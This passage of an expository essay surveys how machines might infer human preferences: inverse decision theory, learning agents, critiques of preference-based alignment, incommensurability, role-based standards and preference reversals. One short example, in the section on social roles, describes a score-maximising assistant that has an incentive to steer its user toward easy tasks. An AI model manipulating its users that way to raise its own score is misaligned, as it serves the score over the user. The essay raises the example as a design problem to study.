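Instead of improving the human model, an observer can look for more revealing behaviour. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study inverse decision theory, which infers how someone weighs different mistakes from decisions made under uncertainty. Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $q$ be the probability of a heart attack given the test results, $c$ the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and $1-c$ the cost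 of not treating someone who is. The expected cost of treating is $(1-q)c$ and that of not treating is $q(1-c)$, so the doctor should treat if

$$(1-q)\,c \le q\,(1-c), \qquad \text{that is, if } q \ge c$$

If she treats everyone with a probability of at least 0.2 and nobody below it, then $c$ is 0.2, and she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as needless treatment. But if every patient arrives with a conclusive test result, $q$ is always 0 or 1. She will then treat exactly those who need it whatever $c$ is, so the observer learns nothing about how she weighs the two mistakes.

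The observer therefore needs borderline cases. Laidlaw and Russell prove that

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients are spread evenly over all probabilities, $p_c$ is 1, and 74 decisions give $c$ to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

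Some systematic errors don't prevent the observer from inferring $c$. If the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them, the observer can work out what those two readings imply and recover $c$ from her decisions as before. If the observer doesn't know which readings she ignores, the number of decisions needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, and the proof requires a further technical condition. But if the observer knows only that she is nearly optimal, even unlimited data won't determine $c$. Limits like those of Kim and colleagues would leave a range of possible values for $c$.

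An experiment could show which readings a doctor ignores, so this part of the human model is empirical. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the doctor would rather be right than wrong. That assumption is normative, though hardly anyone would object to it. It excludes a doctor who wants her patients to die, like the chess player who wants to lose.

The doctor in the paper's model also knows the true probabilities. Suppose a real doctor treats insured patients once the probability of a heart attack reaches 0.1, but uninsured patients only once it reaches 0.3. Someone using the method would infer that she cares less about missing a heart attack in the uninsured, though she may be underestimating their risk. The paper proves theorems but does not test them on real doctors.

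Errors can also reveal what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she values more, so her behaviour doesn't show her preference. An optimist risks the hole to get the reward she prefers, but an observer has to know that she is an optimist to infer her preference from this.

### People who are still learning what they like

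All these methods assume that the person already knows her reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), by a Berkeley group that includes Russell, drops this assumption. A film viewer may try several genres before settling on thrillers, and a recommendation system that treated her early choices as settled preferences would misjudge her. The paper considers two models of such a learner.

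A no-regret learner may choose in any way, so long as her average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. Over $T$ choices $a_1, \dots, a_T$,

$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(a_t) \le f(T), \qquad \frac{f(T)}{T} \to 0$$

A Boltzmann learner applies the Boltzmann rule to her current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true rewards over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer who sees only her choices can recover with an average error that shrinks to zero.

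| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open |
| The probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person's choices | Impossible | Open |
| The size of every reward | Impossible | Possible |

The answers are the same whether the learner faces one choice over and over or her actions change her situation.

The proof of impossibility uses a viewer who picks thrillers from the first evening and never watches anything else. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, and none if all genres are equally good. The observer can't tell these cases apart, so every evening any estimate of the rewards will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them. Finding the best action is easier, because the observer can copy her last choice. With rewards between 0 and 1, this loses at most 1 more in total than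 she does. Copying her is enough to recommend another thriller, but not to choose a film on an evening when there are none.

An observer can learn more from the Boltzmann learner, because she occasionally makes worse choices. An observer who knows $\beta$ can infer her rewards up to a constant from how often she picks each option, though this takes many observations if she rarely picks some of them.

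Every reward can be found, and for a single repeated choice, accurate rewards lead to a nearly best action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a stronger guarantee for finding the best action, one that doesn't get worse when the learner rarely picks some option. They also admit that their Boltzmann learner is unrealistic, since a person with limited mental powers couldn't estimate the rewards so well.

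Both models assume that people get better at serving their own preferences. Anyone can check this in a game with a visible score. But when the observer is trying to infer the reward function, the assumption is normative, because it treats whatever a person settles into as what she wants. On the no-regret model, someone who tries cigarettes at twenty and smokes daily for thirty years has found her best option. Evans and colleagues would allow that she may be giving in to temptation.

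### Treating every signal as a choice

People also reveal preferences by giving instructions, correcting a robot's arm or lining up their shoes by the door. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* describes one method for modelling all of these. The designers specify the options the person was choosing from and a grounding function, which maps each option to something the robot might do. The Boltzmann rule then applies as usual.

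Suppose a robot is about to cross a carpet with muddy wheels, and its owner can press the off switch. If she presses it, the robot stops, and if she does nothing, it carries on. With $\beta = 1$ and stopping worth 0 to her, she presses the switch with probability 0.88 if the crossing is worth −2 and 0.12 if it is worth 2. Pressing the switch therefore multiplies the robot's odds that she minds by about 7, and leaving it alone divides them by about 7.

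Other signals need more careful interpretation. People tend to praise or scold a robot according to how its behaviour compares with what they expected. An untrodden carpet suggests that people have been walking around it. The choice of signal is also informative, since someone who switches the robot off has decided against a gentle correction.

If the signals are independent given the reward function, the robot can multiply their probabilities and work out which kind of signal to ask for next. In simulations on eight grid worlds, demonstrations were most useful at the beginning, and comparisons between two courses of action were better for fine-tuning later.

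The recipe depends on knowing which options the person had in mind. This is mostly an empirical question, and the paper warns that designers may get it wrong. If the owner of the muddy robot was in another room, for instance, she never chose to leave the switch alone, so her inaction is not evidence that she doesn't mind.

The recipe also assumes that every choice roughly serves what the person wants. This assumption is normative, and adding more kinds of feedback doesn't test it, because the robot interprets all feedback by the same rule. Suppose a robot guide tries to steer Alice past the doughnut shop and she switches it off. Under this recipe, she probably wants the doughnut, but under the model of Evans and colleagues, she may want the café and be giving in to temptation.

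## The view that preferences are the wrong target

All the methods described so far aim at a person's preferences, and their inventors disagree mainly about how to infer them. Suppose a machine succeeded and could predict what someone would choose, all things considered, in every situation. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such a machine could still be badly aligned. They call the view they oppose preferentist and divide it into four theses:

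1. People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system aligned with many people satisfies their combined preferences as fully as possible.

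Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe these as a cluster of related views and think most alignment methods assume at least two of them. Russell stresses how far people fall short of the rationality in the first thesis. But he holds the third, since his machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.

### Rankings without reasons

Mathematically, a preference is only an ordering of two options. Philosophers call such a concept thin because it evaluates but describes almost nothing. Thick concepts, such as "cruel" or "honest", do both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form preferences by applying thick concepts, so a machine that records only the resulting order loses the reasons behind it.

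Suppose Maya and Tom both take the train rather than the bus. Maya wants room to work and Tom wants to cause less pollution. The bus company then introduces an electric coach, which is cleaner than the train but has cramped seats. Maya should stay on the train and Tom should switch, but a machine that has recorded only that each of them prefers the train to the bus can't infer this.

Russell can reasonably reply that preferences, in his sense, rank complete futures, including futures with electric coaches, so Maya's and Tom's preferences differed all along. But no machine will ever observe such a ranking. It has to extrapolate from a few choices, which is easier if it knows why people made them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a list of comparisons between whole histories of the universe would take a huge amount of space to store and offer little guidance in a new situation. Someone who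 accepts all this can still aim at preferences and treat reasons as the best evidence about them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several concepts, such as comfort and cleanliness. She then weighs these evaluations according to the context, and may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts on the resulting ranking. The first stage can be complicated because, for instance, to judge whether an act was helpful, she has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it. A machine could try to infer the concepts from decisions by running this model backwards, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information. They offer the model as a framework and do not test it.

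The usual reward function also has trouble with values that extend over time. It scores each step separately, so it can't reward keeping a promise unless the designers include past promises in their description of the present situation. A utility function over whole histories can rank "promised and came" above "promised and stayed at home". But it also allows many more hypotheses about what a person wants, including the kind Armstrong and Mindermann warned about, on which she wants to do exactly what she does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest more restricted notations, such as logics for stating the order in which events must happen, that can express a promise but that a machine can still learn from behaviour.

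### Self-interest, sympathy and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen had argued decades earlier that one ranking can't represent everything that motivates a person. In *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977), he criticised the assumption that people always pursue their own interest, and contrasted two ways they depart from it. In sympathy, another person's fortunes affect one's own welfare. In commitment, someone does what she thinks is right even though she expects to be worse off for it.

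Suppose a woman gives money after a flood. She acts from self-interest if she wants her name on the list of donors, and from sympathy if pictures of the flood distress her and giving makes her feel better. She acts from commitment if she feels little and would enjoy keeping the money, but gives because she thinks people who can afford to give should do so. A single donation can combine all three motives. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, notes that sympathy threatens the standard theory of rational choice less than commitment does, because an economist can still describe the distressed donor as doing what is best for herself.

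Sen concluded that economists needed a richer structure than a single preference ranking, including metarankings, which are rankings of preference rankings. For example, a smoker may prefer smoking to not smoking, yet rank a non-smoker's preferences above her own.

Defenders of preferences can answer that a ranking of complete futures can include commitments. The donor ranks futures in which she does her duty above futures in which she is richer, and another person may rank a fair division above one that favours him. This answer adequately describes their choices. But a utility function that includes such concerns no longer measures how well off the person is, which matters when a machine serves several people at once.

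The fourth thesis often rests on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that a machine and all the people it serves satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and share the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever all the people do. Then the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal.

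Now let the machine divide ten slices of cake between Ann and Ben. Each of them gets a benefit of $\sqrt{s}$ from $s$ slices, so that each further slice adds less. If the machine adds up the benefits, it gives them five slices each. But suppose it adds up their all-things-considered preferences, and that Ann cares only about her own benefit while Ben cares equally about both. If Ann gets $x$ slices, the total is

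$$\sqrt{x} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{x} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{10-x}\right)$$

which is highest when $x$ is 9. Ben ends up with one slice because he is fair-minded. To avoid this, the machine would have to separate Ben's own benefit from his concern for Ann, and his choices combine the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from preferences about what is best overall, and warn that the answers people give in a survey or a training exercise may express neither.

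### Options that no single scale can rank

Some choices are hard even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and looking after his elderly mother. The student found neither option better, but they weren't equally good. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

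Wang also gives a less serious example, the choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. If a woman books Lisbon, the observer sees the same booking whether she slightly prefers it, is indifferent and picked at random, finds the cities incommensurable and picked at random, or found the choice hard at first and formed a preference by thinking it over.

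Philosophers use the small improvement test to distinguish incommensurability from indifference. Suppose the trip to Lisbon becomes €20 cheaper. If she was indifferent before, she should now prefer Lisbon, since even a small advantage breaks a tie. If the cities are incommensurable, the €20 saving probably won't make her prefer Lisbon.

More observations would help only up to a point. Suppose that, over many such choices, she picks each city half the time, with or without the discount, but always takes the cheaper of two otherwise identical trips to Lisbon. No Boltzmann rule with a single utility function and a single $\beta$ fits this pattern. Under the rule, the odds of discounted Lisbon over Barcelona must equal the odds of discounted Lisbon over full-price Lisbon times the odds of full-price Lisbon over Barcelona. The first of these factors is very high and the second is even, so she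 should nearly always pick discounted Lisbon over Barcelona, but she picks it only half the time. The observer could still keep the single utility function by assuming that she makes more mistakes when comparing different cities than when comparing prices. Wang thinks choices alone can't separate incommensurability from equality or uncertainty, because identifying incommensurability takes reflection on the values involved.

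*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the same study as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. They worry that if a machine assumes people can rank all their options, it might steer someone into a career before she has formed any preference between the careers open to her.

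A traditional argument is that a person with gaps in her preferences is irrational because others can exploit her. Suppose the traveller holds a discounted ticket to Lisbon. She agrees to swap it for one to Barcelona, since she prefers neither, and then swaps that for a full-price ticket to Lisbon. No swap went against her preferences, but she is €20 worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Elliott Thornley and others, reply that she can refuse any offer she ranks below something she has already turned down, and would then reject the full-price ticket. If so, rationality doesn't require her to have a single utility function.

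### Using several utility functions at once

Incomplete preferences can still be represented mathematically. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose account Wang adopts, hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. A model can represent this with a set of utility functions, one for each permissible way of weighing the criteria, and rank one option above another only if all the functions agree.

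Suppose the traveller scores each trip for savings and for architecture. She gives savings a weight $w$ and architecture a weight $1-w$, and considers any $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable. Each trip is then worth

$$U_w = w \times \text{savings} + (1-w) \times \text{architecture}$$

| Trip | Savings | Architecture | Value if $w = 0.4$ | Value if $w = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 3 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
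| Lisbon | 6 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper | 6.5 | 3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Lisbon, much cheaper | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Some of the functions rank Lisbon above Barcelona and others rank it below. A small discount on Lisbon doesn't change this, although every function ranks the discounted Lisbon trip above the full-price one. A large discount makes Lisbon better on every permissible weighting. If the two cities had been exactly equal on every weighting, even the small discount would have made Lisbon better. So the model passes the small improvement test, and it can still rule out bad options.

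Wang suggests building a machine on this principle, so that it counts one option as better only if several reward models agree. He contrasts this with Pareto optimisation, a common technique that lists every option that can't be improved on one criterion without losing on another. If the criteria include saving lives and eating cake, the list contains both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, though nobody finds that choice hard. A set of utility functions excludes such cases by limiting the permissible weights on each criterion. But somebody has to choose those limits, and people's choices won't reveal them, for the reasons Wang gives. He doubts that large surveys could either, because few people can reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues' robots learn several utility functions from people who can answer "incomparable",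 so they depend on those people making this distinction reliably.

The set also leaves open what to do when its members disagree. A coin toss would be fine for the holiday, but it seems wrong for Sartre's student, who should think further. Wang argues that people can resolve such choices by deliberating until they form a preference, and that a machine could do the same only by modifying its own objectives, which its designers may not want. The machine can't always ask a person either, since a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. Wang has not tested his proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one reward model.

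Incommensurability is a good objection to representing a person's preferences by one number for each outcome. It is a weaker objection to using preferences as the target, since a machine can learn a set of utility functions and still aim to satisfy the person's preferences.

### What else a machine might aim at

Expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent, but a sadist's preferences can be consistent too. Designers therefore need a further standard to decide which preferences a machine should satisfy. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six possible targets for alignment. To see how they differ, suppose a man who gambles every Saturday tells his banking assistant to bet all his money on a horse.

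| Target | What the assistant would do | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Bet all his money, including the rent | People rarely mean exactly what they say |
| Expressed intentions | Bet only what is in his betting account, if that is what he meant | He may intend something foolish or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Place next Saturday's bet without being asked | People choose things that harm them or others |
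| Informed preferences | Do what he would want if he knew the odds and reasoned well | A well-informed person can still have harmful aims |
| Interests | Protect his savings, whatever he wants | Something may be in his interest without his being entitled to it |
| Values | Ask what it ought to do, for instance if half the money is his wife's | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

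Gabriel adds that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Someone who has had few opportunities may learn to want little, and a machine that satisfied her preferences would help keep her in those circumstances. Observed choices also provide little evidence about what people prefer in emergencies, because most people rarely face them.

A defender of preferences can correct for some of this by considering what people would want if they were better informed, or by ignoring choices made under addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) replies that each correction relies on a standard from outside the theory of preferences. Somebody has to decide how much information is enough and which conditions disqualify a choice. These decisions are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. But the other targets need such assumptions too, since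 somebody has to decide what is in the gambler's interest. An advantage of preferences is that they leave more of that decision to him. A machine that pursues his interests regardless of what he wants may treat a competent adult like a child.

Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, meaning that the machine does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". A principle can combine several targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, lets people do as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Gabriel doesn't expect everyone to agree on the true morality, and thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles. Oliver Klingefjord and others object in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) that Gabriel defines values too vaguely for anyone to build a system around them.

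### Standards that belong to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a narrower target, which is for an AI system to meet the standards that suit its social role. They argue that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. They suggest that a good assistant is uncertain about what its user wants and doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It respects the user's values and lets them develop without manipulating them, and it refuses to help harm other people.

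Proponents of this view argue that developers already train chatbots to meet a standard, though they don't say so. Companies that train chatbots on human comparisons usually ask annotators which of two answers is more helpful, truthful or harmless. An annotator can judge that one answer is better medical advice without having any use for either. On this view, the comparisons are evidence about a standard, and it is a mistake to describe them as the users' preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that such training data also records judgements at one moment, while users and their society continue to change.

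A role also limits what a system should have preferences about. Suppose an assistant scores an average of 9 for correcting a typo and 5 for drafting a contract, and is designed to maximize its daily total. It then has an incentive to persuade its user to bring it typos instead of contracts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give the assistant a complete ranking of ways to carry out a given schedule of tasks, but no preference between schedules. It would try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it gets. They say it remains unclear how to build this into large systems.

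The fourth thesis proposes negotiating standards instead of summing preferences. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, so summing their answers would allow it, while a negotiated standard might give the copyright holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people are more likely to agree on particular rules than on one scale for ranking all outcomes. They also think no company that could realistically build an AI that impartially serves all of humanity would have an incentive to do so. Where people can't reach an actual agreement, a system could follow the rules they would hypothetically accept.

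Critics object that people with bad values can also reach agreements. *Position* (2026), which likewise rejects preferences as the target, warns that negotiating with such people may endorse their values, and argues for a minimum standard that nobody can bargain away. Li notes that negotiation also burdens the groups taking part, and that groups without the institutions to support it may be poorly represented.

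### The same problems inside a role

Wang thinks that role-based standards face the same difficulty as preferences, because a role can have several aims with no fixed rate for trading one against another. One of his cases is a system that allocates donated livers. One version ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 30 and is 500 kilometres away, and another has an urgency of 25 and is 50 kilometres away. With a penalty of 0.01 per kilometre, they score 25 and 24.5, and the first patient gets the liver. With a penalty of 0.02, they score 20 and 24, and the second patient gets it. Experts could agree completely on the system's purpose and still find both penalties permissible.

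Wang is less convincing when he says that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat incommensurability as a form of bounded rationality. They present incommensurability as a feature of human values and deny that rational people need complete preferences. But his main objection holds. A standard with several aims needs a set of permissible weightings as much as a person's preferences do.

A machine also has to learn what a role requires, and its evidence is what people say and do. Suppose it watches a pharmacist who normally sells each customer no more than two packets of painkillers, but one day sells three. The standard may be a strict limit, which she broke, or a duty to prevent overdoses, which she still met because she knew the customer was buying for a large family. The machine has to separate her standard from her errors, as an observer has to separate the chess player's aim from her mistakes.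 It could ask the pharmacist, but her answer would be more behaviour that it has to interpret.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this. They describe human comparisons as data from which machines learn an approximation of a standard, and say that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences to help. Their proposal therefore still requires inference, but it may make inference easier, because people state and teach the rules of a profession more openly than they state their personal preferences, and a machine can compare the behavior of many pharmacists.

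### Richer models of value

Edelman, Gabriel and colleagues want machines and institutions to use "thick models of value". They argue that a record of preferences mixes what people value with impulse, addiction and social pressure. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the record doesn't show whether she is ambitious or giving in to her family. They also consider written principles too loose, because a text can contain slogans as easily as values and needn't specify how the principles relate to each other.

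A thick model restricts what counts as a value without prescribing which values people should have, much as a grammar restricts sentences without choosing what anyone says. Edelman and colleagues describe several possible restrictions. Designers could exclude criteria that are only means to something else, such as getting rich. They could require a value or norm to play a part in people's actual practices, or to serve a recognisable function, such as helping people cooperate. They could also require a new value to improve on an old one by correcting an error or omission in it. The model would store connections between values, such as someone caring about honesty because it makes trust possible. For Maya and Tom, it would record why each took the train.

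Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method developed by Klingefjord and others. Participants consider how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about having an abortion. A language model interviews them about what they would pay attention to when deciding. Some people who at first wanted the chatbot to tell her not to do it, citing the Bible, came to focus on whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one such value to another in this situation becomes wiser. These judgements form the links of a graph, which an algorithm uses to identify the values the group considers wisest.

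In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging for such a divisive question, but it shows that people accepted the procedure, not that the method found what they valued. The interviewer's questions may have helped people express a value they already held or led them to a new one. Edelman and colleagues raise the same worry about AI assistants in general, and leave open how to distinguish real help with moral thinking from subtle manipulation. They also leave open whether values obtained this way can reliably guide a machine's behaviour, and describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

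## Whether people have stable preferences to be found

The inference methods described so far assume that people have preferences before anyone measures them, and that these preferences last long enough for a machine to act on them. Psychologists have doubted this since the early 1970s, when experiments showed that people may choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

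### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The experiments in Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971) used pairs of bets with nearly equal expected winnings. One bet in each pair, the P bet, offered a high probability of a modest prize, and the other, the \$ bet, offered a lower probability of a large prize. In one pair, the P bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning \$4 and a 1 percent chance of losing \$1, while the \$ bet gave a 33 percent chance of winning \$16 and a 67 percent chance of losing \$2.

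In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They had chosen the P bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73 percent) priced the \$ bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83 percent of the students never made it. Students who reversed had rated their original preferences as just as strong as consistent students had, so indifference doesn't explain the pattern.

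These bets were imaginary, so the students had little reason to take care. In a later experiment, 14 students played for real money under a pricing rule that made it best to state exactly what each bet was worth to them. Six reversed every time they chose a P bet, and five did so sometimes. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

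The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments meant to discredit this work as applied to economics, and reported them in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They expected reversals to fade under stricter controls and real incentives. Instead, subjects who chose the P bet reversed their preference 70 percent of the time when money was at stake and 56 percent of the time when it wasn't.

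Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. Someone setting a price starts from the largest prize and adjusts downwards, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the \$ bet. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The difference between the possible losses predicted only people's choices, and the ratio of the prizes predicted only their prices.

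### What a model can do with a reversal

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about the following pair:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | His three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 | 400, 400, 400 |

He chose bet B all three times. Suppose a utility function $u$ represents his preferences and he would rather have more points than fewer. By his final prices, bet A is worth the same to him as 550 points and bet B the same as 400, so

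$$u(A) = u(550) > u(400) = u(B)$$

But his choices require $u(B) > u(A)$. No utility function satisfies both conditions, however he feels about risk.

Like the traveller with the ticket to Lisbon, he could lose through trades he is willing to make. If he bought bet A for 550 points, swapped it for bet B and sold that for 400, he would lose 150 points. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to persuade eleven students to change such answers. Six changed them readily, three changed them only after hearing about this series of trades, and two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

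A probabilistic model can handle these answers, but it has to interpret them. The simplest interpretation is that the inconsistency is noise. If each of his six answers favours bet B with the same probability $q$, the likelihood of three answers for B and three for A is $q^3(1-q)^3$. This is highest at $q = 1/2$, which implies that he is indifferent. Even then, the probability of the exact pattern is only 1 in 64. A model with a separate rationality parameter $\beta$ for each task can raise this to 1 in 8, either by treating his choices as perfectly reliable and his prices as coin tosses, or by doing the reverse. The two explanations fit equally well but imply opposite preferences between the bets.

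Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random error could explain the answers of whole groups. They supposed that a proportion $p$ of answers came from a true preference for the P bet and the rest from a true preference for the \$ bet, and that people misreported their preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Under this model, the observed frequencies determine $p(1-p)$, which can't exceed 0.25. All three experiments gave a higher value, so no value of $p$ fits the data.

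This rules out one kind of noise, but noise that differs between bets can produce lopsided results too. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, imagine 100 people who are evenly split between the two bets and value both at the same sum on average, but are less certain about the value of the \$ bet. Offered a somewhat larger sum, each would take the \$ bet over the sum with probability 0.27 and the sum over the P bet with probability 0.93. The probability of making both these choices and also picking the P bet over the \$ bet is

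$$0.27 \times 0.93 \times 0.5 \approx 0.13$$

so 12 or 13 people will go round in the direction of the usual reversal. Only two or three will go round the other way.

A designer could instead add the context to the model. Let $U(x)$ be what a bet is worth to the student and $b_k(x)$ the distortion that task $k$ adds, so that he answers as if the bet were worth

$$V_k(x) = U(x) + b_k(x)$$

Such a model can predict both his choices and his prices, but the designer can infer only the sum of preference and distortion for each task. In his final prices, bet A is worth 150 points more than bet B. Suppose further choices showed that bet A would need another 50 points for him to find it as good as bet B. If pricing adds no distortion, he prefers bet A by 150 points. If choosing adds none, he prefers bet B by 50. If the two tasks distort the difference equally in opposite directions, he prefers bet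 A by 50. To say which is right, the designer has to treat one task as authoritative, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

Methods that treat every human signal as a choice guided by one reward function have difficulty when a person's purchases and stated prices consistently imply different preferences. A machine that learns from both may average them into a preference the person never expressed.

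### Whether practice finds a preference or creates one

Paul Slovic concluded that people often construct preferences when asked for them, rather than recalling them. On this view, the student has no hidden ranking of the two bets that a better method could uncover. Kanwal and Tran (2026) apply this view to AI in a workshop paper, *Constructive Alignment*, and cite similar effects outside gambling. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, though the figures are equivalent.

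Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can also be wrong about what they have just chosen. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26 percent of the switches. Some justified the choice with features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

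The same group later got similar results with jam and tea in a supermarket and with survey answers on moral questions. In another study, people who had accepted a switched face tended to pick that face when they saw the pair again. But failing to notice a switch doesn't prove that someone had no preference. The faces belonged to strangers and nothing depended on the choice, so participants had little reason to remember it.

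Plott interpreted reversals differently. His discovered preference hypothesis, proposed in 1996, is that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives before their behaviour reflects them. If he is right, people's early answers to an unfamiliar question are poor evidence of their preferences.

Some experiments support him. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), Grether and James Cox had people price bets repeatedly in an auction with feedback. By the fifth round, reversals in the usual direction no longer outnumbered the opposite kind. People who priced the bets individually behaved much like the bidders in the first round but not in the fifth, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the change. The economists Kim and Hoffman let participants play lotteries and see the results before the experiment. After this practice, the participants' selling prices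 agreed with their choices.

Loomes and Pogrebna found stable preferences without training people to state prices. Their 101 participants faced a P bet with a 0.7 chance of £15 and a \$ bet with a 0.3 chance of £40. The researchers offered each bet against nine sure sums from £4 to £12, four times each, and estimated the sum at which each person would choose the bet half the time. They compared these values with eight direct choices between the two bets. Only 10 people strictly reversed their preference, choosing one bet more often but valuing the other more highly. When asked to state the values themselves, the same participants reversed in the usual way, choosing the P bet but valuing the \$ bet more highly. They also gave every bet a higher value than their choices implied.

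This is the best evidence here for a stable ranking that a machine could infer, at least from simple choices between gambles. It also suggests that stated prices caused most of the earlier reversals. But consistent choices don't show that choosing reveals preferences more accurately than pricing does, since people may apply the same shortcut every time. Bidders in an auction may likewise become consistent by copying the going price.

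In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for wine, but nearly everyone still priced the better of two wines above the other. A machine that only has to choose a wine could rely on this stable ranking, but one that has to decide how much of someone's money to spend would need the unstable prices.

Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes later evaluations most when the original preference was weak or uncertain. People may therefore discover some preferences and construct others. To tell them apart, researchers could randomly assign people facing an unfamiliar decision to different kinds of practice, with different starting prices and orders of experience. The groups should converge on the same distribution of rankings if people already have preferences to discover, but each group should become consistent in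 its own way if practice creates the preferences. People can practise small gambles repeatedly, but not having children or choosing a career, so the results may not carry over to the decisions where they matter most.

### Choosing for a later self

Even clear preferences can change. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people's priorities shift over a lifetime, with peer approval mattering more in adolescence and close relationships in old age. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks how someone should make a decision if her values will later change, perhaps because of that decision.

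Suppose Nadia, a teacher, is considering a job in corporate law. By her present values, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 4. If she stays, her values won't change. If she leaves, she will come to care more about status and money, and will rate her new life at 12. She would stay based on her present values. But if only her later values counted, she should leave, because she would rate her life higher as a lawyer (12) than she would as a teacher (10).

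Pettigrew's solution is to combine the utilities of a person's different selves in a weighted sum. If Nadia's later self gets weight $w$ and her present self gets $1-w$, leaving is worth

$$4(1-w) + 12w = 4 + 8w$$

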